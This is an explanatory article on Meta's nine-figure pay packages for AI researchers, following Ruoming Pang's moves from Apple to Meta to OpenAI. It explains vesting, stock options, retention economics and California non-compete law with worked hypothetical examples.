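# Meta's nine-figure pay packages for AI researchers and Ruoming Pang's move to OpenAI

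## Who is Ruoming Pang, and how did he go from Apple to Meta to OpenAI?

Ruoming Pang is a computer scientist who specialises in systems for training and running large AI models. In July 2025 Meta hired him away from Apple, where he led the team that built the company's language models. His pay package at Meta was reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years. He left for OpenAI in February 2026.

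The technology news site The Information first reported Pang's move from Meta to OpenAI on 25 February 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the hire to the site, according to Pardesi's Reuters article *OpenAI hires ex-Apple models head from Meta, The Information reports*. Pang had left Meta the week before, after OpenAI had pursued him for several months. Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not disclose his title, duties or pay.

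The evidence for the move is a company's statement to a news outlet. The $200 million figure has weaker support because it comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and Pang's contract has never become public.

### Fifteen years at Google, four at Apple

Pang studied computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Southern California, and earned a doctorate at Princeton in 2006. *Ruoming Pang*, a career profile on The Org, lists him at Google from July 2006 to August 2021.

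Much of his early work there had nothing to do with AI. From 2012 to 2017, according to a profile in Business Today (2026), he worked on Zanzibar, a system he co-founded that decides whether a user may open a particular file, video or calendar. Each request waits for Zanzibar's answer, so Google's products would slow down or fail if Zanzibar did. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, reported that the system held trillions of access lists and handled millions of requests per second, answering 95% of them in under 10 milliseconds. Over three years of use, it was available more than 99.999% of the time, which amounts to at most about five minutes of downtime a year.

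Pang later led speech recognition research at Google and helped develop Lingvo, a software framework for building and training neural networks. His Google colleagues thought he knew machine learning and infrastructure equally well, according to Wallstreetcn's *14 billion yuan can't keep him!* (2026), though the article names none of them.

Apple hired Pang in August 2021. By 2025 he ran its foundation models team of roughly 100 people, most of whom reported to him directly. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which a company builds many features. The team's models powered Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, which include summaries of emails and web pages.

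### What AI infrastructure work is

A large language model is essentially a set of billions of adjustable numbers. Training means repeatedly feeding the model text, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. No single chip has enough memory or speed to train a large model, so engineers split the model and its data across many chips, often thousands, which have to exchange results constantly. If one chip fails or one link is slow, the rest may sit idle. Infrastructure work means building the software and computing clusters that keep all this running.

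Pang's team at Apple built such a system, called AXLearn. *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on which Pang is the corresponding author, explains how it works. A researcher writes a short description of the model and the training method. AXLearn works out how to divide the model among the available chips, which intermediate results to keep in memory and which to recompute later, and which low-level routines run fastest on that make of chip. It produces a program that runs across the whole cluster. While the program runs, another part of AXLearn monitors the machines, saves copies of the partly trained model, and handles faults.

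AXLearn's design reflects two decisions that a leader in this field has to make. The first is how to save researchers' time. In AXLearn, about ten lines of code were enough to add a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, to more than 1,000 experiments. Lee and colleagues estimate that the approach of DeepSpeed, a rival system, would have required changes to over 4,000 lines of Apple's code. They built AXLearn and chose the measure, so the comparison probably favors it. The second decision is which chip suppliers to rely on. AXLearn runs on graphics chips and on Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, so Apple can use whatever capacity is available and cheap. Over several years, hundreds of engineers used AXLearn to train thousands of models.

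*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence, describes one with about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers mentioned above. To make it practical to run on Apple's devices, the developers trained it to work with parameters stored in two bits each, so each can take one of four values. A larger model runs on Apple's servers.

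Business Today called experienced leaders of large-scale AI systems scarce. That is a journalist's judgement, not a count, but it is plausible. Only a handful of companies own the largest clusters, so only their staff get to practise on them. The work also requires someone who can discuss model design with researchers, discuss networks and failing hardware with engineers, and manage a hundred people across both groups.

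Meta planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centres in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). One per cent of the lower figure is $640 million, about three times Pang's reported package. The comparison is crude, because data centres do much besides training models and nobody outside Meta knows what Pang's work saved. But it suggests why a company might pay so much for an engineer who could make its chips a little more productive.

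### Why Meta was hiring

Meta released Llama 4, the latest version of its language model family, in April 2025, and it was a disappointment. Critics accused the company of publishing benchmark figures that made the models look more competitive than they were. Meta repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and had no "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek all had one.

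Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by buying talent. He tried to buy whole start-ups, including Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity, but they turned him down. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labels and supplies training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal.

On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), a division combining all of Meta's existing AI teams with a new lab for the next generation of models. ("Superintelligence" has no agreed definition but usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.) Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, joined to lead AI products.

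Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. In the memo that founded MSL, which Fortune published in full, he wrote that he had spent months meeting people at Meta, rival labs and start-ups to assemble a "small, talent-dense effort". He wanted it to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Seven of the eleven recruits named in the memo had worked on OpenAI's models. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the losses to a break-in at home.

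Most of the eleven were known for the models they had helped create. Only Joel Pobar was described mostly by his work on systems. He had worked on inference (running finished models) at Anthropic, and before that on performance tools at Meta. Zuckerberg did not say so, but if the memo is a fair guide, the early team was short of people who could run the systems used to train models, and Pang would have filled an obvious gap.

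### Why Apple let him go

News of Pang's departure from Apple broke on 7 July 2025, a week after the memo. Gurman's Bloomberg story, *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* (2025), put Meta's offer at tens of millions of dollars a year. Later Bloomberg reporting in The Japan Times put the total at more than $200 million over several years. Gurman wrote that Meta declined to comment, but Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg poaches top Apple AI exec for Meta’s 'superintelligence' team* stated that Meta had confirmed the hire.

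Apple did not try to match the offer. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the sum far exceeded what Apple paid any of its leaders except Tim Cook, the chief executive. Pang's team reported to Daphne Luong, who reported to John Giannandrea, the senior vice president for AI, so matching Meta would have meant paying Pang far more than his boss's boss.

Apple may also have had less reason to try to keep him than a year earlier. Its new AI leadership was considering building the next version of Siri on models from OpenAI or Anthropic instead of those from Pang's team. Apple was still developing an in-house version, but the discussions had hurt morale, and Tom Gunter, one of Pang's top deputies, had left in June. Gurman reported that several more engineers were telling colleagues they planned to leave. Pang did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, so we can only guess whether any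 of this influenced him.

### Where Pang worked inside Meta

The division Pang joined changed shape within weeks. In August 2025 Wang split MSL into four groups, in what Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, counted as the fourth overhaul of Meta's AI work in under six months. Field (2025), in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, quoted Wang's memo on what each would do:

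- TBD Lab, a small team under Wang himself, trains Meta's largest models.
- FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's long-standing research lab, supplies ideas for TBD Lab to try at scale. Rob Fergus ran it, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, brings the research into Meta's products.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel, builds computing clusters, data systems and developer tools for AI work across Meta.

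Pang's place in this structure is unclear. Pardesi wrote that Pang oversaw AI infrastructure for MSL, but Ramani and Frenkel held the top job at MSL Infra. An unofficial *Meta AI Organization Chart* lists Pang as head of infrastructure inside TBD Lab, on a separate branch from Ramani's group, which probably explains the discrepancy. If the chart is right, he was responsible for the systems that the model-builders used directly, and worked alongside the leads for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and post-training (the later stages that shape how a model behaves).

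In January 2026 Zuckerberg created another organisation, Meta Compute, to manage the company's supply of computing capacity. Its two heads, Santosh Janardhan and Daniel Gross, report directly to him, according to Mann's *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz*. Pang left about a month later. Meta lost a senior builder of training systems, but other people ran its data centres and shared AI tools.

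### The vocabulary of a pay package

Recruits like Pang have to wait for the full $200 million. Packages above $100 million typically pay out over several years, according to *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025), and much depends on the terms. The examples below follow one imaginary engineer who joins a listed company on 1 July 2025, and they leave out salary for simplicity.

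| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted stock unit (RSU) | A promise to deliver a company share on a future date if the employee is still there. | She gets 80,000 RSUs when the share price is $500, a promise worth $40 million on paper. |
| Vesting | The point at which promised stock becomes the employee's own. Someone who leaves normally loses whatever has not vested. | From her second year on, 5,000 shares vest every quarter, and she can keep or sell them. |
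| Vesting cliff | A first period of employment, commonly twelve months, before which no stock vests. | Her first 20,000 shares vest on 1 July 2026, and she gets none of them if she leaves on 30 June. |
| Signing bonus | A payment for joining, usually in cash and early on. | She receives $5 million in her first month. |
| Repayment clause | A term that makes an employee return some or all of a signing bonus after leaving early. | If she resigns within a year, she owes the company the full $5 million. |
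| Performance condition | A target, such as a share price or a milestone, that the employee or company must meet before part of the pay is earned. | She gets another $15 million only if her team releases a new model by the end of 2027. |
| Headline value | The total reported for a package if every payment, condition and share-price assumption comes good. | Newspapers report a $60 million package: $40 million in stock, the $5 million bonus and the $15 million for the new model. |

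## What was in Meta's nine-figure pay packages?

Pang would have received the full $200 million only if he had stayed at Meta for years and the company's shares had done well. His contract is private, so the best evidence of its terms comes from people with knowledge of Meta's offers who spoke to reporters in the summer of 2025. They described the packages for senior AI recruits in general and said much less about any one person's.

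### The parts Bloomberg described

Mark Gurman and Riley Griffin of Bloomberg reported that the packages generally consisted of a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part. 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M* quotes the passage.

The salary and bonus were often large cash payments. Meta might also raise the bonus for a recruit who had to give up a significant stake in a start-up, since the unvested part could become very valuable if the start-up did well. Recruiters call a payment that replaces such losses a make-whole award. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a later review in the AI newsletter The Batch, also described Meta offers with large cash bonuses and compensation for forfeited equity. Pang came from Apple, a listed company, so the start-up provision probably did not apply to him. Meta may have paid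 him for any unvested Apple shares he left behind, but that is a guess.

TipRanks, a financial news site that closely paraphrased the Bloomberg story, wrote that much of the money depended on performance targets and years of service. Recruits might not receive all of it if they left early or if the stock did badly. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an earlier article in The Batch, said the Meta shares might take more than the usual four years to vest.

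The meaning of "performance targets" is unclear here. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*, took them to be targets for Meta's stock, but they could also be goals for the recruit or the team. The warning about a weak share price would apply to any RSU, with or without a target.

The difference can be large. The imaginary engineer's 80,000 RSUs were worth $40 million on paper when they were granted at a share price of $500, and newspapers would have reported that figure with or without a price condition. If the price has dropped to $400 by the time the RSUs vest, she still gets $32 million. But if half of them vest only when the price reaches $600, she loses that half at $400 and gets $16 million.

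Performance targets would have been a departure for Meta. In 2025 its top executives' RSUs depended only on continued service, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the annual filing that covers senior officers' pay. Those awards vest in equal quarterly parts over four years, but Meta had used longer schedules before. An award made in March 2020 to Susan Li, now the chief financial officer, began vesting in February 2023 and will continue to vest quarterly until November 2027.

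### How Pang's figure grew

Gurman first reported a figure of tens of millions of dollars a year, and two days later Bloomberg reported a total of more than $200 million over several years. The two figures are compatible, since $200 million averages $50 million a year over four years or $40 million over five. These averages are only illustrations, because the exact number of years is unknown and the payments may not have been even.

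9to5Mac compared several years of Pang's pay with one year of Tim Cook's when it wrote that the larger number reportedly exceeded even Cook's pay at Apple. Cook made $74.6 million in 2024, as Shibu noted. If Pang's package ran for four years, he would have averaged about a third less than that per year.

Other retellings made a more serious mistake by describing the whole $200 million as a signing bonus. That would have given Pang all the money early on, subject only to any repayment clause. Bloomberg reported that the package included a signing bonus, but that it was a smaller part than the shares. The size of the bonus is unknown.

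### WIRED's account of larger and faster offers

Zoë Schiffer of WIRED had reported different terms about a week earlier, which Siegler quotes in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*. Meta was offering top researchers up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million of it in the first year, and had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff. Schiffer's sources said the stock in the first year's pay vested immediately.

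Immediate vesting makes shares almost as good as cash. According to Siegler, a technology writer, a recruit could presumably sell the shares whenever Meta allowed employees to trade, but would owe tax on them immediately, at a little over 50% for someone living in California. He assumed Meta would want some way to recover the money from a person who left right away, but did not know whether the offers included one. A $300 million package that paid $100 million in the first year would have about $200 million left for the other three years, or about $67 million a year.

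Bloomberg's sources said recruits earned their stock slowly, but WIRED's said they would own it almost on arrival. For someone who left after about seven months, as Pang did, the difference could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

Both accounts may still be right, because they may concern different people. Schiffer also reported that none of the OpenAI researchers who moved to Meta had received the $300 million offer. So her figures seem to come mostly from offers that people refused, while Bloomberg described the packages of people Meta hired. It would make sense for Meta to save its most generous terms for the people who were hardest to recruit.

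Still, this does not show that Pang's stock vested slowly, and his terms remain unknown. Matt Deitke, another recruit, reportedly accepted a package with up to 40% of the money in the first year, so large early payments were not limited to the refused offers. TipRanks, following Bloomberg, called Pang's package in line with those of Meta's other major AI hires, but that is too vague to show how quickly his stock vested.

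Later coverage sometimes combined the two accounts. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, wrote that Meta's largest deals typically included stock grants "often vesting immediately", then immediately mentioned Pang's $200 million. This could suggest that Pang's shares vested when he joined, which Bloomberg's account of his package does not support. Fortune used generative AI to help write the first draft of the article, and an editor then checked it.

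Meta rejected the figures in WIRED's report. Spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false and said that people had "misrepresented" the packages "all over the place". Meta declined to comment when Axios asked about recruits' pay, so its denials do not help much in working out the real numbers.

### The argument over $100 million bonuses

The argument about Meta's offers had started in mid-June, before MSL existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on his brother Jack's podcast, Uncapped, that Meta had made "giant offers" to many people on his team, with "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more than that in yearly pay. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) reported on 17 June that he also said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

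In a CNBC interview on 20 June, quoted by Barron's *Tech Trader*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the market rate for top AI talent "kind of unprecedented" in his 20 years as a technology executive. But when employees asked about Altman's claim at a company meeting on 26 June, he said Altman was "just being dishonest".

Bosworth objected that Altman made the offers sound universal. He said Meta had a small number of leadership roles to fill, and the people who could fill them commanded a premium. According to *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*, The Verge's report on the meeting, he also accused Altman of leaving out that OpenAI was making counter-offers, which helped create the market for these few people. He also objected to the phrase "signing bonus", saying the terms consisted of "all these different things", according to *Meta is offering multi-million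 pay for AI researchers*, a TechCrunch article.

*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, citing WIRED, reported that Bosworth acknowledged offering some new hires total compensation of $100 million. TechCrunch considered that sum plausible for a very senior leader over four years, since most of Meta's top officers already earned between $20 million and $24 million a year.

Lucas Beyer's denial was more direct. He was leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, and several reports had linked the three to $100 million bonuses. Gerut reports in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta* that Beyer called this "fake news" in a post on X. When another user suggested that Altman had picked the figure to make people with smaller offers feel cheated, Beyer agreed and called it "a brilliant move".

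Beyer's denial is better evidence than Altman's or Bosworth's general statements because he knew what Meta was paying him, but it covers only him and at most two colleagues. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate and its actual offers look small. Bosworth had good reason to play down the newcomers' pay because he was talking to a workforce whose median pay had been $417,400 the year before.

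Siegler concluded from WIRED's reporting that Altman had been closer to the truth than Bosworth. If a recruit gets more than $100 million in the first year, and the stock vests immediately, it hardly matters whether it is called a signing bonus. That is a fair point about the form of the pay, but Bosworth has the better case on how common the offers were. Ten or so offers is a lot for one rival's research staff, but far fewer than the whole team.

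### Deitke's $250 million and Tulloch's $1.5 billion

Two other names came up in the press that summer, with figures larger than Pang's.

Matt Deitke was 24 and had dropped out of a doctoral programme at the University of Washington. At the Allen Institute for AI, a research lab in Seattle, he had worked on Molmo, a chatbot that handles images and sound as well as text. He then co-founded a start-up called Vercept. Meta reportedly offered him about $125 million, then doubled the offer after he said no and Zuckerberg met him in person.

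The New York Times put Deitke's final deal at $250 million over four years, "with potentially up to $100 million" in the first, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Deitke has to stay all four years to receive the full amount. The word "potentially" implies that he could receive less than $100 million in the first year, but the conditions are not public.

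If Deitke does receive $100 million in the first year, he would average $50 million a year over the other three. Pang would average the same amount if his package also ran for four years, so a large early payment to Deitke could account for most of the gap between their packages. Some of that payment may have been compensation for his stake in Vercept, of the kind Bloomberg described. This is speculation, but it would help explain why a 24-year-old researcher was apparently offered more than the head of Apple's models team.

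Andrew Tulloch worked on machine learning at Facebook, now Meta, before he moved to OpenAI and later co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta tried to rehire him with a billion-dollar offer that might have reached $1.5 billion over six years or more. He had not accepted when Axios wrote about the offer in August 2025, but he later joined Meta and has since left.

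The $1.5 billion was a maximum. The Journal put the starting package at about $1 billion, so roughly a third of the headline figure depended on performance, presumably through bonuses and a rising share price. The package also covered at least six years, while the offers in WIRED's report covered four. Stone called the Journal's report "inaccurate and ridiculous". He may have meant that Meta never offered anything close to this, or that the total rested on absurd assumptions. Tulloch's figure deserves less confidence than Deitke's because the only evidence is an anonymous account and a general denial.

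### How this compares with ordinary pay at Meta

Meta already paid its researchers generously before the nine-figure offers. Lutz put research scientists' total pay at $305,000 a year for mid-level roles and $581,000 for senior ones. The best-paid research engineers could earn a base salary of $440,000, and stock and bonuses could double or triple that, which would take a few past $1 million.

In June 2025, two sources told Newcomer, a technology newsletter, that Meta was offering people with experience building generative AI models packages ranging from $8 million over four years to $20 million a year, largely in stock. These middle-tier offers received far less attention than the nine-figure packages.

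The table converts the figures to yearly amounts. For the four largest, it simply divides the headline value by the number of years.

| Who | Pay per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median Meta employee, 2025 | $388,200 | Meta |
| Research scientist at Meta, mid-level to senior | $305,000 to $581,000 | Lutz |
| Experienced builders of generative models, offers in June 2025 | $2 million to $20 million | Newcomer |
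| Meta's finance, product, operating and technology chiefs, 2025 | $20.1 million to $24.5 million | Meta |
| Pang, if the package ran for four years | just over $50 million | Bloomberg, via Shibu |
| Deitke | $62.5 million | New York Times, via Axios |
| Top offers to OpenAI staff | up to $75 million | WIRED, via Siegler |
| Tulloch, if the package ran for six years | up to $250 million | Wall Street Journal, via Axios |

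On these assumptions, Pang's pay was about 86 times that of a senior research scientist at Meta and about twice that of the best-paid of the four executives.

The executives' pay figures count stock at its value on the day Meta granted it, but the amount they receive can be very different. In March 2025 Meta set out to give Bosworth $22 million in RSUs. It calculated the number of shares from an average price of $701.32, but the price on the grant date was $586, so the award was worth $18.4 million. In the same year, RSUs worth $66.6 million vested for him. Most came from older awards, and the share price had risen steeply since Meta granted many of them. The value of Pang's $200 million package could also have risen or fallen with the share price.

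### An executive plan with public terms

Meta has published the terms of one set of nine-figure pay packages, which are for executives. The terms are not evidence of what Pang or any other researcher was offered, but they give a checkable example of how a company can arrive at such a figure.

Meta gave its top executives stock options on 20 March 2026, about a month after Pang left. They were the first such options since the company went public in 2012, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said they were for executive officers and other senior leaders responsible for the company's most consequential bets.

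A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the exercise price is $1,000 and the share trades at $1,200, the holder can buy the share, sell it and keep the $200 difference. If the share trades at $900, the option is not worth using, but an RSU is still worth something.

Chen and Yu report in *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* that Bosworth, Chris Cox (the chief product officer) and Javier Olivan (the chief operating officer) got 79,324 RSUs each, and Li got 43,267. Each of the four also got 653,865 options.

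The options come in seven batches, with exercise prices from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12. Meta's shares closed at $592.92 on the day the company filed the terms with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The share price would have to rise by 88% to reach the lowest exercise price and more than sixfold to reach the highest.

If the share price reaches a batch's exercise price by 14 February 2028, the whole batch vests that day, provided the officer still works at Meta. A batch that misses this date still vests, but in instalments up to 15 August 2030. All the options expire in March 2031, and they are worth nothing unless the share price rises above the exercise price before then.

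The next table shows what Bosworth's package would be worth at three share prices, if everything had vested and before tax.

| Meta share price | RSUs | Options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $592.92 (24 March 2026) | $47 million | nothing | $47 million |
| $1,116.08 (lowest exercise price) | $89 million | nothing | $89 million |
| $3,727.12 (highest exercise price) | $296 million | $626 million | $921 million |

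News coverage led with the figure in the last row. Li's total on the same basis is $787 million, because she has fewer RSUs. At $3,727.12, the most expensive batch only breaks even, so all of the $626 million comes from the six cheaper ones.

That price would make Meta worth $9.46 trillion. Gerut (2026) noted in April, in *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI ambitions back in the spotlight*, that no company had ever come close to that value. Nvidia, then the most valuable company, was worth $5.3 trillion. Ken Mahoney, an investment manager Gerut quotes, thought the options were good for keeping people and cost Meta nothing up front, but he did not expect the top target to be within reach any time soon.

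Meta's own accounting puts a much lower value on the options. At the end of March 2026, the company still expected to record about $495 million in expense for the whole grant of 19 million options. That works out to roughly $26 an option, or about $17 million for one officer's 653,865 options. The headline value of those 653,865 options is more than 35 times as high.

The gap for Pang's package would have been much smaller if his stock consisted of ordinary Meta shares, as Bloomberg reported. Axios described the AI recruits' packages as heavy in "stock options", which would make them far riskier, but given Bloomberg's report, Axios probably used the term loosely.

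Chen and Yu point out that large companies usually reserve pay of this kind for the chief executive. They compare Meta's awards with Tesla's award to Elon Musk, which runs for ten years and also requires the company to meet operating milestones. Meta's officers need only a higher share price, but they have about half the time. The price had barely moved by the summer. On 6 July 2026 Olivan sold some of his Meta shares for $600 to $603 each, according to Meta's *Form 4* (2026), a filing on share sales by company insiders. The price still had to rise by about 85% from there before even the options with the lowest exercise price would be worth exercising.

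## How strongly can unvested stock hold someone who wants to leave?

A large stock grant that vests slowly makes resigning expensive. Nobody outside the deal knows how much Pang gave up when he left Meta after about seven months, but a hypothetical package of the same size shows how widely the amount can vary.

### Leaving a $200 million package after seven months

In a hypothetical example, a researcher joins a listed company on a package worth $200 million over four years, made up of $4 million in salary, a $16 million signing bonus and $180 million in RSUs. She resigns after seven months, having earned about $580,000 in salary. The share price has not moved since she joined.

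If the RSUs vest in 16 equal quarterly instalments of $11.25 million, she has received two by the time she leaves, so she keeps $22.5 million in stock and loses $157.5 million. With a twelve-month vesting cliff, she keeps no stock and loses all $180 million. If the first year's stock vests as soon as she joins, as WIRED's sources said of some Meta offers, she keeps $45 million and loses $135 million.

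She may also have to return part of her signing bonus. If a repayment clause covers the first year and the amount owed falls by one twelfth of the bonus with each month worked, she owes five twelfths of $16 million, or about $6.7 million.

| How the stock vests | Stock kept | Stock lost | Total pay for seven months, after the bonus repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quarterly instalments | $22.5 million | $157.5 million | $32.4 million |
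| Twelve-month cliff | nothing | $180 million | $9.9 million |
| First year's stock at once | $45 million | $135 million | $54.9 million |

Newspapers would have called each of these a $200 million package, but before tax, she leaves with more than five times as much under the most generous version as under the least generous.

The cliff also gives her a strong reason to wait. If she stays another five months, $45 million in stock vests and she no longer owes the $6.7 million. Together, these are worth more than $10 million a month on top of her salary. If the stock had vested quarterly from the start, staying two more months would bring her only one more instalment of $11.25 million.

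If Pang's contract had the usual one-year cliff, he left about five months too early to receive any stock. Perhaps it had no cliff, or OpenAI paid him for the loss, or he wanted to go anyway. His exit date is consistent with all three explanations.

### When the share price changes

The cost of leaving also changes with the share price. Suppose the researcher works for Meta, which used a price of $700 a share to set the size of her grant. She would have started with about 257,000 RSUs. After two quarterly instalments, she would have 225,000 unvested RSUs, worth $157.5 million at the original price.

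At $592.92, Meta's share price about a month after Pang left, her remaining RSUs are worth $133.4 million, so she would give up $24 million less by leaving. At $800 they would be worth $180 million, as much as the whole grant was worth on the day she joined.

Suppose half of her stock vests quarterly as before, and the other half vests only if the share price reaches $1,050, 50% above the starting price. If she resigns while the price is still $700, she keeps $11.25 million and loses $168.75 million on paper, more than she would lose without the price target.

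But she may doubt that the shares will ever reach $1,050, the price at which that half of her stock would be worth $135 million. If she puts the chance at one in five, that half has an expected value of $27 million. She would also lose ordinary shares worth $78.75 million, so her expected loss from leaving is about $106 million. Despite appearances, the target has made the package easier to leave.

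A distant price target may do even less to keep people than this calculation implies. Boudreau and co-authors at the University of Southern California studied top US executives between 1996 and 2006 whose stock options were "underwater", meaning that the exercise price was above the market price. Underwater options were associated with more voluntary departures, even after the researchers accounted for the value the options still had because the share price might recover. An RSU with a price target is similar, since it pays nothing unless the share price reaches the target.

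### What a rival has to pay

The $157.5 million that the researcher loses with quarterly vesting is pay for 41 months of work she has not yet done. If she leaves, another employer will pay her for those months. Her real loss is therefore the expected value of what she would have received by staying, minus what the new employer will pay over the same period.

A simple rule captures the choice. She leaves if

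**N > S + R − P**

where:

- S is the expected value of everything her current employer would still pay her if she stayed.
- R is the part of the signing bonus she has to repay.
- P is the expected value of everything the new employer would pay her over the same period, including any award for joining.
- N is the most money she would give up to have the new job, because she prefers the work, the colleagues or the management.

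The right-hand side is the financial hold. With quarterly vesting and a flat share price, S is about $161 million, including her salary, and R is about $7 million. If a rival offers her $1 million a year in salary and $20 million a year in stock, P is about $72 million over 41 months, and the hold is $96 million. With the other assumptions unchanged, the hold would be about $118 million with a twelve-month cliff and $73 million if the first year's stock had vested at once.

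The rival can use a make-whole award to offset what she would lose by leaving. An extra $96 million would leave her financially no worse off, so any preference for the new job would be enough to make her move. If she would give up $40 million to work there, the rival needs to add only a little over $56 million. If the rival replaces all her forfeited stock and pays back the bonus as well, she ends up about $68 million richer than if she had stayed.

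Such awards are common for senior managers. The Center On Executive Compensation's *Leveraging Pay Programs in the Fierce Competition for Executive Talent* notes that new employers typically replace the unvested stock on the same vesting schedule. The recruit then loses little by moving, but would lose the replacement stock by leaving the new employer before it vests.

The researcher may also value her unvested stock at less than its market price, because most people dislike having so much of their future income depend on one company's shares. Alvin Chen (2025) reports in *Employee Stock Options*, a research review, that chief executives tend to value their options below the value given by a standard pricing formula, while lower-level managers tend to value theirs above it. She also has to consider whether she will keep her job for four years. After Meta's repeated reorganisations in 2025,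 a recruit might reasonably have discounted stock due in 2028 or 2029.

### Why earlier earnings weaken the hold

Losing $96 million matters less to someone who is already rich. Economists usually assume that each extra dollar is worth less to a person the more she has, and in one common version, every doubling of wealth is equally valuable.

Suppose two researchers have the same contract and the same rival offer, and each would give up $96 million by leaving. Both like the new job enough to accept half as much wealth to take it. One has $2 million in savings, so she would end up with $163 million if she stayed and $67 million if she left. She stays, because $67 million is less than half of $163 million. The other has $100 million in savings, so she would end up with $261 million if she stayed and $165 million if she left. She leaves, because she would keep well over half.

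In the rule, N grows with wealth, which is a problem for a company that pays a lot at the start. A large signing bonus and early stock may be the only way to attract someone with other good offers, but they leave her with less to lose by leaving and make her better able to afford the loss.

Pang's wealth is not public, but after 15 years at Google and four at Apple, much of that time in senior jobs, he probably did not need Meta's money to live comfortably. Some rich people still care a great deal about pay, perhaps as a sign of how much an employer values them, so we cannot infer from this how he weighed the decision.

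### What California law lets an employer do

Meta has to rely on money partly because it cannot stop its Californian researchers from joining a rival. Under *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, a contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business is void, with a few exceptions. Under *section 16600.5*, such a contract is unenforceable wherever the parties signed it, and an employer must not try to enforce it.

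The exceptions mainly concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership. California's Supreme Court refused to add another in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), according to Vaquill's legal guide *California Non-Compete Section 16600 in 2026* (2026). Edwards, a tax manager, had agreed not to serve certain clients for 18 months after leaving the accounting firm. Andersen argued that the law should permit such narrow restrictions, but the court held that it did not.

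This protection is weaker outside California. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a former employee of DraftKings, a betting company based in Massachusetts, who had taken a similar job with a competitor's California subsidiary. The court applied Massachusetts law, as his contract specified. Meta and OpenAI are both headquartered in California, so Pang's move probably didn't raise this problem, although trade secret law still applied to anything confidential he had learned at Meta.

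Companies also cannot safely solve the problem by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. Google, Apple and other Silicon Valley companies did so illegally, and the resulting class action ended in a $415 million settlement in 2015 (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, *The Option to Quit*, 2018).

California allows a company to cancel stock that has not vested. The leading case concerned a Citigroup plan under which employees could use part of their pay to buy company shares at a discount. Those who resigned within two years lost both the shares and the money they had spent on them. In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc* (2009), a former employee argued that this broke the state's rules on paying wages when a job ends. The California Supreme Court sided with Citigroup because the company owed him no earned wages. Canceling an ordinary RSU is easier for an employer to defend, since the employee has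 not paid for it.

Vested benefits have much stronger protection. Michael Muggill left the Reuben H. Donnelley Corporation in July 1960, after qualifying for its retirement plan, and joined a competitor that October. The company then cut off his pension. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.*, the California Supreme Court held that the company could not do this just because he had joined a competitor.

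Federal judges have been less strict. According to *Non-Competes-Stock Option Forfeitures*, a client alert from the law firm Cooley, the Ninth Circuit let IBM take back a former employee's gains from vested options under a narrow non-compete term. That decision is probably a poor guide now, because the California Supreme Court later rejected an exception for narrow terms in *Edwards*. Pang could most likely keep any vested Meta stock he had when he joined OpenAI.

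### Could the new repayment law have helped Pang?

California also passed a law against "stay-or-pay" terms, which make workers pay if they leave a job. The governor approved California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) in October 2025, but it covered only contracts made on or after 1 January 2026, so it could not have applied to a contract that Pang signed in 2025 and never changed.

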